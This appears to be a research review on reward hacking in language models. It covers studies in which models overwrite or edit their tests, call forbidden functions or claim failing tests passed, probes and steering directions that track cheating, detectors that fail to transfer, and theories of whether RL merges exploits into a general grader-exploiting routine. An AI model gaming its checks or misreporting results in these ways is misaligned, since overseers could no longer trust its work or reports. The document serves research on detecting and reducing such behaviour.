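In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) studied exploits that models learned on their own. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, by reinforcement learning on programming problems, and allowed them to overwrite the function that tested their code. The prompt didn't suggest this, but both models tried it from the start. Their first attempts usually failed because the models wrote new tests that their own solutions couldn't pass. The models went back to honest solutions, received little reward, and then learned to replace the tests with print statements that could not fail.

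Wu and Tang extracted directions for three concepts (shortcuts, deception and evaluation awareness) from pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. They measured each direction in Phi-4-mini's and Llama's attempts throughout training. The shortcut score rose with the rate of exploits, and it separated exploits from other attempts with an AUC of 0.97, compared with only 0.51 to 0.57 for directions for wordiness, formality and code style. The deception score rose slightly in both models. The evaluation-awareness score rose moderately in Phi-4-mini and hardly changed in Llama.

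From this ranking, Wu and Tang infer that the models represent the exploit mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking and not as a strategy aimed at an evaluator. This seems to count against "model the evaluator and satisfy it", but their example sentences make the inference doubtful. In one shortcut pair, both speakers mention a metric that rewards closing support tickets. The first decides to close tickets without fixing anything, and the second decides to fix the underlying problem. Subtraction mostly cancels the mention of the metric and leaves the decision to exploit it, which is very close to what the evaluator-modelling hypothesis describes.

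The sentences for evaluation awareness are instead about being watched. One speaker notices a test and decides to perform for the observer, while the other is absorbed in the problem. A model can know exactly what a test suite checks without sensing that it is being watched. Awareness of a grader might also be equally strong in honest and dishonest attempts, since programmers think about tests in both cases. A direction for that awareness would then fail to separate honest from dishonest attempts, even if every exploit depended on the awareness.

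The ranking is therefore evidence against one version of the hypothesis, in which the model cheats because it thinks about who is watching. It provides little evidence about another version, in which the model predicts scores and looks for the easiest way to earn them. To test that version, researchers would need pairs that differ in whether the speaker works out what a grader rewards, with the decision to exploit it held constant.

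The shortcut directions that Wu and Tang extracted before and after reinforcement learning were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. Training seems to have made the models use an existing concept more often, which fits the idea that pretraining supplies much of what an exploit needs. However, the directions came from how the models read English sentences. Training on code was unlikely to change that, so a new circuit for exploits could have developed without altering the directions.

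Interventions gave weaker results than one might expect from the AUC of 0.97. In one set of runs, Wu and Tang removed the shortcut direction from the activations while the models wrote their training attempts. The final exploit rate fell from 99.9% to 72.3% in Phi-4-mini and from 78.9% to 53.4% in Llama. The direction seems to contribute to the exploit, but the models could still learn the exploit without relying much on it.

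Lowering the reward for attempts with high shortcut scores worked much better, cutting the rates to 24.9% and 15.1%. This shows that the score identifies exploits well, but not that the direction causes them, because penalising exploits discourages them however researchers detect them. Basing the penalty on a language model's reading of the attempts worked almost as well, with final rates of 31.6% and 23.6%.

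The study covers only one exploit, rewriting tests. A direction taken from its sentences about support tickets and customer surveys could be used to detect cheating in code, which shows that the signature is not confined to programming. It is not yet known whether activation along that direction would also rise when a model flatters a user or pads an answer.

### Detectors that do not carry over

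Other detectors transfer poorly between unlike exploits. Those in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* transferred well between sycophancy and length bias but poorly to or from code gaming, where the AUC was at most 0.62. A detector trained on code gaming reached 0.84 on code gaming itself, so the poor transfer doesn't mean that code gaming is hard to detect.

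These detectors use the activations of the reward model, not those of the policy, which writes the answers. Code and conversation look so different that the reward model might process them very differently, even if the policy used one routine to find both exploits. The results therefore show only how the reward model represents exploits, and they are compatible with the same work's finding that training on code gaming makes a model more sycophantic.

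The researchers also used each detector to reduce the rewards for suspicious answers, and here the transfer looks stronger. A detector trained on code gaming reduced sycophancy from 72.4% to 54.8%, although it was bad at recognising sycophancy. This is weak evidence that the two exploits have something in common, because in another comparison a detector trained with randomly chosen negative examples reduced sycophancy by a similar amount, from 67.6% to 49.2%, despite an average AUC of only 0.58. Reducing rewards with a poor detector apparently weakens training in general, which makes every exploit that depends on training rarer.

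*Mechanistic Origins of Specification Gaming*, an anonymous submission, examines the policy itself by comparing three versions of a Qwen-3 model, each trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The pairs favoured flattery for the first version and length for the second, while the third was trained on ordinary pairs. Subtracting the third version's average activations from those of the other two gave a direction for sycophancy and one for verbosity. At layer 6, the angle between these directions was 85.2 degrees (90 would mean they had nothing in common). A probe trained at that layer to recognise the verbose version got almost every case wrong when tested on the sycophantic one.

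The submission concludes that the two exploits, flattery and verbosity, use separate circuitry. Its measurements in later layers are evidence against this, because the angle shrank to 17.1 degrees by layer 35, the last one. Flattery and verbosity could start out separate and end in a shared tendency to write effusive text, or the later layers could reflect a side effect of training that both versions had in common.

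Neither reading is well supported, because the three versions behaved alike. Their average sycophancy scores were all about 0.41, and the version trained on long answers wrote only about 1% more than the ordinary one. The submission interprets this as a hidden goal that ordinary tests can't detect. A simpler explanation is that the training changed the activations without teaching the exploits. The directions would then distinguish three sets of training data rather than two exploits.

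The interventions were inconclusive. Adding the sycophancy direction at one strength raised the ordinary version's score slightly, from 0.422 to 0.455, but doubling the strength eliminated this increase. Ablating the direction made the models produce loops of punctuation. At layer 6, the direction accounted for 87% of the variation in the activations, so removing it destroyed most of what the layer represented.

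### What else a detector might recognise

A detector learns whatever distinguishes the two groups of examples it is trained on, which may not be the property researchers want to detect. Suppose a model cheats by copying a number from its prompt. A probe on the model's activations might detect this with an AUC near 1, but a one-line program that checks whether the answer appears in the prompt would do as well. The probe's success would then show only that the activations contain information about the text, as they necessarily do.

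*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) shows how hard it is to rule out such cues. For each of three model families, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on *School of Reward Hacks* and another on ordinary instructions, gave both the same prompts, and trained classifiers to tell from the activations which copy was writing. On copies trained on mixtures of the two datasets, the classifiers' scores generally rose with the share of exploits in the mixture. The scores also agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's judgements of the answers.

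However, the labels record which training data a copy had received, not whether a particular answer was an exploit. The two datasets differ in tone, subject matter and quality as well as honesty, and any lasting difference in style would help the classifier. Wilhelm and colleagues also found that the score peaked early in Llama's reasoning and late in Qwen's. A common process should arguably appear at a similar stage in both, although the models may order their reasoning differently.

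The danger of surface cues is clearest in *RH-Detect*, where the detectors are language models that read transcripts. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to answer yes or no to the question of whether a transcript contained an exploit, using either free-form answers or multiple-choice questions. The table gives the AUC on each format:

| Training | Free-form answers | Multiple-choice questions |
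|---|---|---|
| None | 0.783 | 0.587 |
| On free-form answers | 0.997 | 0.445 |
| On multiple-choice questions | 0.492 | 0.999 |

Each detector was almost perfect on the format it was trained on and no better than chance on the other, where it did worse than the model had before fine-tuning. If it had learned a general concept of exploiting a grader, it should have kept at least some of the model's earlier ability on the other format. But sycophancy appears only in the multiple-choice questions, so the format and the kind of exploit changed together. The failure might mean that sycophancy differs from the other exploits, or only that each detector learned patterns specific to its format.

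Transfer within the free-form answers was uneven too. The researchers tested on each of six datasets in turn after training on the other five. The average AUC rose from 0.859 to 0.895. AUC rose on five datasets but fell from 0.869 to 0.729 on *School of Reward Hacks*.

Language models with no special training do better. Given a general description of reward hacking, the best one reached an AUC of 0.962 on five kinds of free-form exploit. This is good evidence that the exploits fit a common label, but not that they share a computation.

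Detectors that read activations may still use more than surface cues. When the adversarial auditing researchers compared genuine answers with exploits that earned similar rewards, GPT-4, which saw only the text, scored the genuine answers 0.44 higher on average, and the detector scored them 0.68 higher. This comparison favors the detector, which had learned from examples of these exploits, while GPT-4 had not. The researchers also ruled out that the detector was relying on the typical difference between preferred and rejected answers. On a test set built so that this cue pointed the wrong way, its average AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.79.

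### A state that builds up before cheating

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) avoided many surface cues by extracting a direction from texts that contain no exploits. They had three models write short stories about 50 everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or merging code, in which the work went either well or badly. The models could not state how the task was going or use emotional words. The difference between the average activations for the two kinds of story gave a direction that the researchers call task badness.

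To check what the score measured, the models were shown failed tests along with a sentence stating how many times the fix had failed and how many seconds the test had taken. The score rose with the number of failures up to about ten, then levelled off. It did not rise comparably with the number of seconds, so it was not just tracking larger numbers.

They then followed the score in programming tasks whose tests contradicted each other, so the model could pass only by cheating, for example by editing a test. In Qwen3.6-27B, the score rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the activation's total size over the ten turns before the model first edited a test. In runs without cheating, it rose by only 0.2 points. After the edit, the score fell almost to its level in runs on a solvable task, but it stayed high in runs where the model kept failing without cheating.

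There was no score at which Qwen always cheated. In 73% of the runs without cheating, the score at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated. The rise in score within a run better separated runs with cheating from those without, but its AUC was only 0.77. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues compare the state to pressure that makes cheating more likely without forcing it.

Steering shows that the direction has an effect. The table gives the share of runs with cheating, at doses that left the models' other abilities largely intact:

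| Model and task | Direction subtracted | No steering | Direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, first contradictory task | 39% | 97% | — |
| Qwen, second contradictory task | — | 41% | 87% |
| Gemma, contradictory task | 20% | 42% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS, forbidden answer function | 4.0% | 18.7% | 16.5% |

On the first task, subtracting a random direction left Qwen's cheating rate unchanged. Subtracting a direction for nostalgia lowered it only to 83%, one for the task being impossible to 80%, and one for desperation to 64%. Task badness therefore represents more than difficulty. When the researchers split it into an emotional part and a remainder, subtracting the emotional part lowered cheating to 33%, and subtracting the remainder lowered it to 70%. Much of the effect thus comes from something like a bad mood.

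The pattern differed in other settings. GPT-OSS could call a forbidden function that returned the correct answer, and its score was as high in honest failures as in runs where it cheated. Subtracting the direction still made it cheat less, but adding it had no clear effect. On another task, Gemma could copy a competitor's file, and steering did not change its behavior. The instructions didn't say clearly whether copying was allowed, so the researchers suggest that the state affects only cheating that a model regards as forbidden.

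Task badness fits the description of a common trigger well. At moderate steering strengths, Qwen still recognised that the tests contradicted each other, but steering changed how long it kept trying honest fixes. When it cheated, it edited the test and gave the same sort of excuse whether the researchers had added or subtracted the direction. The direction therefore seems to affect whether the model cheats, but not how. The same trigger can precede exploits that need different steps in different tasks, such as editing a test or calling a forbidden function.

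This state is unlikely to precede every exploit, because a model can flatter a user in its first reply or pad an easy answer before anything has gone wrong. A user's repeated objections might produce a similar state and push the model to give in, but the experiments didn't include such conversations.

At twice the moderate steering strength, Qwen stopped cheating, but this result is misleading because it no longer detected the failures that would have led it to cheat. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly claimed that failing tests had passed. Even moderate steering was about ten times as large as the natural rise in this state before an exploit, so natural changes in the state probably explain only part of the cheating.

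### Testing for a cause across unlike exploits

Researchers could look for a common cause by extracting a direction from one exploit and using it to intervene on another that looks different on the surface. For example, a model might rewrite tests, agree with opinions its users have only hinted at, and pad answers for graders that reward length. Researchers could extract a direction from the test rewriting and subtract it while the model talks to users.

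The honest examples should resemble the exploits as closely as possible. Editing a test can be honest if the test contains a mistake and the user has asked the model to fix it. Agreement is honest when the user is right, and a long answer is honest when the user wants one. A detector that had learned to recognise edits, agreement or length would fail on such pairs. The activations should also come from the model's own attempts, shortly before it commits to the exploit, because activations recorded after it has written the exploit can reflect the text it just produced.

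If subtracting a direction taken from test rewriting reduced both test rewriting and unwarranted agreement, the two would have some cause in common. The model should still agree with users who are right, and subtracting random directions or ones that represent a bad mood or general caution should have a much smaller effect. Subtracting a direction taken from unwarranted agreement should also reduce test rewriting. Padding might not change at all, since a fixed habit could produce it.

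Such a result could still come from a trigger. To find out, researchers could tell the model to pass the tests by any means, or to win over a particular user, and subtract the direction while it tries. If the model can no longer work out what the tests check or what the user believes, but still programs and converses normally, the direction is probably part of a computation that both exploits use.

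A negative result would be harder to interpret. Exploits could share a procedure but use unrelated directions, like the two artificial languages for addition, and models can work around a missing direction, as Wu and Tang's did during training. After a negative result, researchers would have to trace the procedure itself, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition.

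## Would training find a shared computation if one existed?

Reinforcement learning might never find a shared exploit routine, even if one would use less of the network's capacity than the separate tricks. In most grokking experiments, a network trains on the same examples thousands of times while weight decay shrinks the weights that don't help it fit them. Language models face much less of this pressure, and may face almost none once their separate exploits earn full reward. The best argument for merging is that when graders vary, old tricks often fail on new ones, so a routine that also works on unfamiliar graders would earn more reward.

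### Do accurate networks switch to simpler solutions?

The forum commenter who compared exploits with grokking also gave a reason to doubt the comparison. Replying to a 2022 post by the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra, the commenter asked whether training would make maximising reward a model's whole objective or only one component alongside other rules of thumb. Grokking suggested the first outcome, although the commenter noted that it mostly occurs with weight decay. For the second, the commenter cited *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) as evidence that a network with good accuracy won't move to a better hypothesis, even a simpler one.

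Shah and colleagues built datasets in which several features could each predict the correct label. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces the boundary between the two classes needed. The simplest feature needed only one, while the complex features arranged the classes in alternating bands and needed several. In one test, the data contained one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each of which perfectly predicted the label. Scrambling all the complex features had no effect on the network's performance, but scrambling the simple one reduced its accuracy to chance.

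The researchers then made the simple feature less reliable, so it could predict at most 95% of the labels. The networks still used only that feature and got about 95% of new examples right. Their accuracy on the training examples was between 98% and 99.9%, so they must have memorised most of the exceptions. When the researchers removed the simple feature from the data, the same kinds of network learned the complex features and got everything right.

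These networks learned the simplest solution and never learned a better but more complicated one, so they aren't examples of training missing a simpler solution. They still give the commenter's conclusion some support, because a language model could similarly learn an easy habit that satisfies most graders, store a few exceptions, and never develop a routine that handles all the graders.

Whether training would find a shared computation depends on which solution is easier for the model to learn. Predicting what a grader will score highly is much harder for an untrained network than writing long answers, but the difference may be small for a model that has read a great deal about tests and examiners. Shah and colleagues also trained each network on a single task, so their experiments don't test whether training would find a solution that is complicated for any one task but simpler than learning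 a hundred separate solutions.

### Less pressure to simplify

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, the networks train on 60% of the sums modulo 31, about 577 examples, and every update uses all of them. After 15,000 epochs, a network has trained on each example 15,000 times. Developers of language models usually repeat their reinforcement learning prompts far fewer times. The model also writes new answers on each pass, so even a repeated prompt doesn't give it the same data again.

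Weight decay is usually much weaker too. In its common form, each update multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. If nothing else acts on a weight, after t updates it has shrunk to about

e^(−ηλt)

of its original size. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, which are typical of grokking experiments, 10,000 updates reduce it to less than a ten-thousandth. Suppose instead that a language model trains for 1,000 updates with η = 0.000001 and λ = 0.1. The weight then loses about 0.01% of its size.

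Such weak decay would put little pressure on a network to discard an exploit it no longer used. A general routine could develop alongside the old exploits without replacing them, and a model might still use an old exploit whenever it recognised a familiar test file. Premise 4 of the comparison with grokking, that training replaces the separate exploits with the more efficient routine, would then be only half true.

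Late improvement in reinforcement learning can look like grokking without having the same cause. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) describes models trained on a single problem that keep improving on test problems after mastering it. The researchers attribute the gains mainly to the part of the training loss that depends on reward, and distinguish them from grokking, which weight decay strongly affects. The gains were larger when training also encouraged varied answers. Otherwise, the model improved little after about step 150, when its accuracy on the training problem levelled off.

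### When every answer scores the same

Many developers use a method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and the update depends on how each answer's reward compares with the rest. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) gives the formula for this comparison, known as the advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer *i*, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated over the whole group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a coding task and only one passes. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each failed attempt has one of −0.58.

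Now suppose that all four pass. Two attempts return hard-coded answers, one edits the test, and one uses a general routine for satisfying graders. Every reward equals the mean, so the numerator and the standard deviation are both zero. Standard implementations set the advantages to zero in this case. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that others add a small number to the denominator, which also makes the advantages zero. Training can't favour the general routine over the other three, even if it uses far fewer of the network's resources.

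*ExTra* (2026) proves that the part of the gradient that depends on reward is exactly zero in such a group. If the developers also penalise the model for moving away from a reference version of itself, the only remaining gradient comes from that penalty, which favours answers the reference version would have given and has no particular tendency to favour a more efficient routine.

These groups become common as a model masters its tasks. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all g attempts in a group get the same pass-or-fail reward with probability

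p^g + (1 − p)^g.

A group of eight attempts gives no gradient if all of them succeed or all of them fail. The chance of this is 0.8% when the model succeeds half the time, 66% when it succeeds 95% of the time, and 92% when it succeeds 99% of the time. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups gave no gradient at the worst point of one run.

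*EP-GRPO* (2026) mentions two ways to reduce the problem of groups in which all rewards are equal. One replaces these groups with new samples, which directs training towards tasks with mixed results. The other calculates advantages from how uncertain the model was about each token. This provides a signal even when all rewards are equal, but it doesn't specifically reward a more compact solution.

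A reward model gives finer scores and rarely scores two replies exactly the same, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. Two replies with scores of 0.90 and 0.91 have advantages of −1 and 1, just as if they had scored 0 and 1. Training on flattery could therefore continue long after training on coding exploits had stalled. But the extra training would teach the model the reward model's finer preferences, which would add to the residual for flattery instead of encouraging a merger.

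Even when scores on one prompt are equal, other prompts still change the network's weights. The pressure to merge exploits, if there is any, must come largely from tasks where the model's existing ones sometimes fail.

### How common a strategy is at the start

Before a model masters a task, training tends to favour whichever successful strategy it already uses most. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* shows this with a simple model of one task. Each strategy has a logit that determines how often the model uses it. On average, an update changes that logit in proportion to

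pᵢ × (rᵢ − average reward),

where pᵢ is the probability of strategy *i* and rᵢ is its reward.

Suppose a model uses a separate exploit in 10% of its attempts and a general routine in 2%, and the rest fail. Both strategies earn a reward of 1, so the average reward is 0.12. The separate exploit's logit grows in proportion to 0.10 × 0.88 = 0.088, and the general routine's in proportion to 0.02 × 0.88 = 0.018. Geodesic proves that the ratio between two equally good strategies keeps moving in favour of the one that started ahead, as long as the updates follow their average exactly.

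Real training uses a limited number of samples, so its outcome depends partly on chance. When two strategies started out equally likely in Geodesic's simulations, different runs favoured different ones, depending on what the model happened to try early. Two language models trained from the same starting weights with the same graders could therefore turn out differently, with only one developing a general routine.

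A strategy that is rare at first can still take over if it earns a higher reward. In another of Geodesic's simulations, honest attempts earn 0.8 on average and an exploit earns 1. If the exploit is rare at first, the model learns to work honestly and switches to the exploit only after much more training. A general routine that earned slightly more than the separate tricks would also take over eventually in this simulation, but developers might stop training before then. The simulation has one task and treats each strategy as a separate option, so it leaves out the main advantage of a shared routine, which is that practice on one task could improve the routine for others.

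*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) includes an experiment where such learning did carry over. Models first learned from a corpus and then went through reinforcement learning. The experiment varied how often the corpus showed a switch to a particular option, the hammer. When the switch made up 1 in 23 decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to use it, and reinforcement learning closed 83% of the gap to the best possible policy. When the switch was rare, reinforcement learning strengthened the existing preference and left the models worse off.

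In one run, a model never tried the hammer on one of the rules during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching to it on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. How often a model had tried the hammer at a decision barely predicted whether that decision improved. Improvement depended instead on whether switching became common across the whole run. Training can therefore spread a strategy to cases where it has never earned a reward. But the rules in this experiment all required the same kind of switch, and they are much more alike than a test suite and a human rater.

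Models trained with reinforcement learning can also keep several strategies and learn when to use each. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that already knew more than one style of reasoning trained on two kinds of problem in a number system with 11 elements. With each of three mixtures of these problems, the models reached nearly perfect accuracy, and the share of answers that used one of the styles closely matched the share of problems it suited. The models had learned to choose a style for each problem, and there is no sign that training merged the styles. A model with one exploit for test suites and another for human raters could do equally well by learning which grader it faces.

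### A toy model of reward-seeking

The forum post *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical model to examine when training on many tasks would favour reasoning about reward over narrower skills. It classes an AI's attempt at a task as reward-seeking if the AI reasons about how to get reward and acts accordingly. In every other attempt, the AI relies on a local skill, a set of rules of thumb that work in one environment, such as a particular coding task with its grader.

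Let q be the probability of a reward-seeking attempt in some environment, s the average reward when the model seeks reward, and h the average reward when it uses its local skill. The expected reward is

R = q·s + (1 − q)·h.

All three quantities change during training, and each stays between 0 and 1 because it follows an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. If training follows the gradient of R, the pressure on each one is proportional to:

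- q(1 − q)(s − h) for the tendency to seek reward
- q·s(1 − s) for skill at seeking reward
- (1 − q)·h(1 − h) for the local skill

A separate constant for each, called its learnability, sets how quickly it responds.

With invented starting values of q = 0.01, s = 0.6 and h = 0.4, and equal learnabilities, the pressures on them are about 0.002, 0.0024 and 0.24. Reward-seeking works better at first, but the local skill improves about a hundred times as fast as skill at seeking reward because the model uses the local skill in 99% of attempts. The local skill soon catches up, and reward-seeking stops becoming more common while it is still rare. In a single environment, reward-seeking can become the main strategy only if the local skill improves slowly enough or skill at seeking reward improves very quickly.

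More environments can change this result. Suppose there are 100 environments with the same starting values, and that an increase in reward-seeking in one carries over fully to the others, while local skills don't carry over at all. The pressure on q then adds up to about 0.2, and the pressure on each local skill is still 0.24. Reward-seeking could now take over before the local skills catch up.

*Physics of RL* defines the critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs, and the relationship is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. The pattern also appeared in simulations with up to 10,000 environments, where starting values varied and learning carried over better between similar environments. *Physics of RL* rescaled the distances between environments to make the results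 comparable, so the actual numbers of environments mean little.

The model assumes much of what premise 2 is supposed to establish. In it, a tendency to seek reward carries over between environments and, in the simulations with varied environments, does so at least as well as local skills. If exploits had nothing in common, that assumption would be false and adding environments wouldn't help. The model therefore explains how training could find a shared routine if one exists, but it is not evidence that one does. Measuring transfer between exploits tests the assumption only roughly, because transfer can have other causes.

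The author also describes several simplifying assumptions as unrealistic: that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, that the effects of different environments simply add up, and that improvement in a local skill doesn't improve reward-seeking. The last is unrealistic because a model that reasons about a test suite still has to write code. The author expects that dropping this assumption would make reward-seeking easier to reach, since it could benefit from skills the model had learned without reward-seeking.

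One commenter objected that the model in *Physics of RL* has no term for how much the network must learn. If a single reward-seeking skill could replace many local skills, the network would have less to learn, so training might favor that skill however rare it was at first. But if reward-seeking depended on a local skill in every environment, the network would have to learn both, and improving the local skill alone might take less learning. These two cases correspond to small and large residuals, respectively, in the compressibility inequality.

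The same commenter pointed out that arithmetic also works across many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward, so variety could favour general honest skills too. Another commenter argued that the model doesn't separate whether an AI plans ahead from whether it treats the grading process as something it can influence. An AI could plan carefully to pass a test without considering changing the test. This distinction matters for exploits because the author's definition of reward-seeking also covers an AI that reasons about its grader and then does exactly what the developers wanted.

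One proposed test of the theory is to fine-tune language models so that reward-seeking is common enough to study, and to choose tasks where it gives an advantage. Researchers would then train copies on one environment or several, and check whether reward-seeking could start out rarer and still win when there were more environments.

### Reward as a builder of separate habits

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that these are usually about the task. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives one of his examples, an AI with a rule such as "if there is trash near the centre of view, grab it". When grabbing trash earns a reward, training strengthens that rule. It would strengthen a thought about reward only if that thought had contributed to the action. Fixed habits such as copying visible outputs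 or opening with a compliment could form this way.

Turner also rejected the argument that selecting for high reward must produce a system that pursues reward. If a robot earns rewards by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally strongly for reaching the goal, approaching red things and obtaining reward. The rewards therefore don't determine which of these the robot will pursue.

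*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the same forum, notes that the writer Gwern disagrees with Turner and argues that many reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target. It asks for proofs or experiments that could settle the matter. The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Turner claimed that trained systems won't mainly value the reward signal for its own sake. A model can hard-code answers without valuing reward, and a general exploit routine wouldn't require valuing it either.

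Language models also weaken one of Turner's original arguments, as he has since acknowledged. He had assumed that a system would form its main goals before it had a concept of reward. A pretrained language model already has that concept, so reasoning about reward can contribute to its early successes, and training can then strengthen that reasoning. Turner's 2022 argument also allowed for the effect of variety that *Physics of RL* later modelled, since training on tasks as different as mazes and sonnets could strengthen the same thoughts about reward.

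Training could produce separate habits rather than one shared computation, much as evolution gave humans separate drives. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, but humans don't generally pursue that as a goal. They have drives such as hunger, fear and affection, which helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* describes hunger as a product of ancestral selection that people today can satisfy fairly easily. Similarly, a model selected for high scores could end up with one drive to make tests pass and another to please users.

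The analogy between evolution and training has limits. Human ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness for evolution to connect to their behaviour, whereas a language model already has a concept of a grader. Training also changes the network's weights directly, while evolution changes genes, which influence a brain only indirectly. And a grader scores an attempt soon after it ends, but an animal's reproductive success may not become clear for years.

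Even if the analogy holds, it doesn't predict complete separation. Hunger and fear are separate drives, but a hungry person and a frightened person use the same memory, language and ability to plan. Similarly, a model with several separate reasons to exploit its graders could still use the same method to search for weaknesses.

According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a model could obtain the maximum reward with a separate motivation for each reward function if developers used only a handful. If the model often encountered new environments where none of these motivations worked but it knew which actions would score well, training would strengthen more general motivations, such as a desire for reward. The post also notes that many current models probably finish training without learning certain exploits that would have earned reward, because they never tried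 them.

### The choice of learning rule

The solution a network finds also depends on its learning rule, which combines a method for calculating how much each neuron contributed to the error with an optimiser that uses the result to change the weights. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, networks grokked when trained with Adam, a standard optimiser, or with any of eight alternatives. Networks that used only the sign of each gradient, or that sent the error signal back through fixed random connections, were among those that never got past memorising.

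All the networks that grokked used the same trigonometric algorithm, but the number of neurons it occupied depended on the learning rule. With Adam, it occupied the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. When the researchers adjusted the learning signal to be equally strong for every neuron, the number rose to 254, and accuracy on unseen sums fell only slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%. The number of neurons involved in an exploit would therefore be a poor guide to how far a network had merged its exploits, because the same computation can be concentrated or spread out.

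The difference also affected how quickly the networks learned new operations. A network with the concentrated addition circuit learned subtraction in 640 epochs, compared with 1,540 for one with the spread-out circuit and 1,410 for an untrained network. Most of the advantage came from nearly unused neurons, which the network could use for subtraction. Neither circuit helped with multiplication, which took both networks at least 1,800 epochs and an untrained one 1,200.

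If exploits behave similarly, how quickly a model learns a second one could depend on the model's spare capacity as well as on what the two exploits share. To interpret faster learning as evidence of a shared routine, researchers would need to compare models trained with the same learning rule.

The effect on circuit size also appears outside arithmetic, in a language model with 30 million parameters. Under one combination of Adam and weight decay, 24% of the neurons in certain layers were nearly unused. Adjusting the decay for each neuron reduced this to 1.3%, and a common variant of Adam reduced it to 0.9%. These results concern how many neurons a model uses. Researchers have not yet tested whether the learning rule affects how a model combines exploits.

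### When merging is more or less likely

Training would be most likely to find a general routine if developers repeatedly closed one loophole and left others open. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task after its developers have blocked a familiar exploit. In seven attempts, it tries that exploit and fails. In the eighth, it works out what the new grader checks and finds another weakness. The successful attempt has an advantage of 2.65, and each failed attempt has −0.38, so training strongly reinforces the reasoning that found the new weakness. If this happened with hundreds of different graders, training could strengthen a general routine across all of them, but would strengthen each old trick only a little.

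If the developers instead closed every loophole the model could find, only honest attempts would succeed, so training would strengthen honest work. Variety therefore favours a general exploit routine only when enough of the graders have flaws. The model also has to use the routine sometimes from the start, because if all eight attempts relied on the blocked exploit, they would all fail and the model would learn nothing from them.

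Merging is less likely when a few graders stay the same throughout training, because once the model has learned a habit for each, most groups of answers receive equal scores. Penalties for long reasoning could also favour separate habits. Stronger weight decay might encourage merging, but it could also damage abilities the model learned in pretraining, and no experiment has shown what strength would merge exploits in a language model.

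Training may also be more likely to find a shared computation for some kinds of exploit than for others. Developers can create thousands of coding tasks with different tests, which gives a model many opportunities to learn a routine for exploiting automatic graders. For conversation, they may use a single reward model, and a fixed habit of praise and agreement could score well with it. Training might then merge many coding exploits into one routine and leave flattery as a separate habit, even if one routine for both would have been more efficient.
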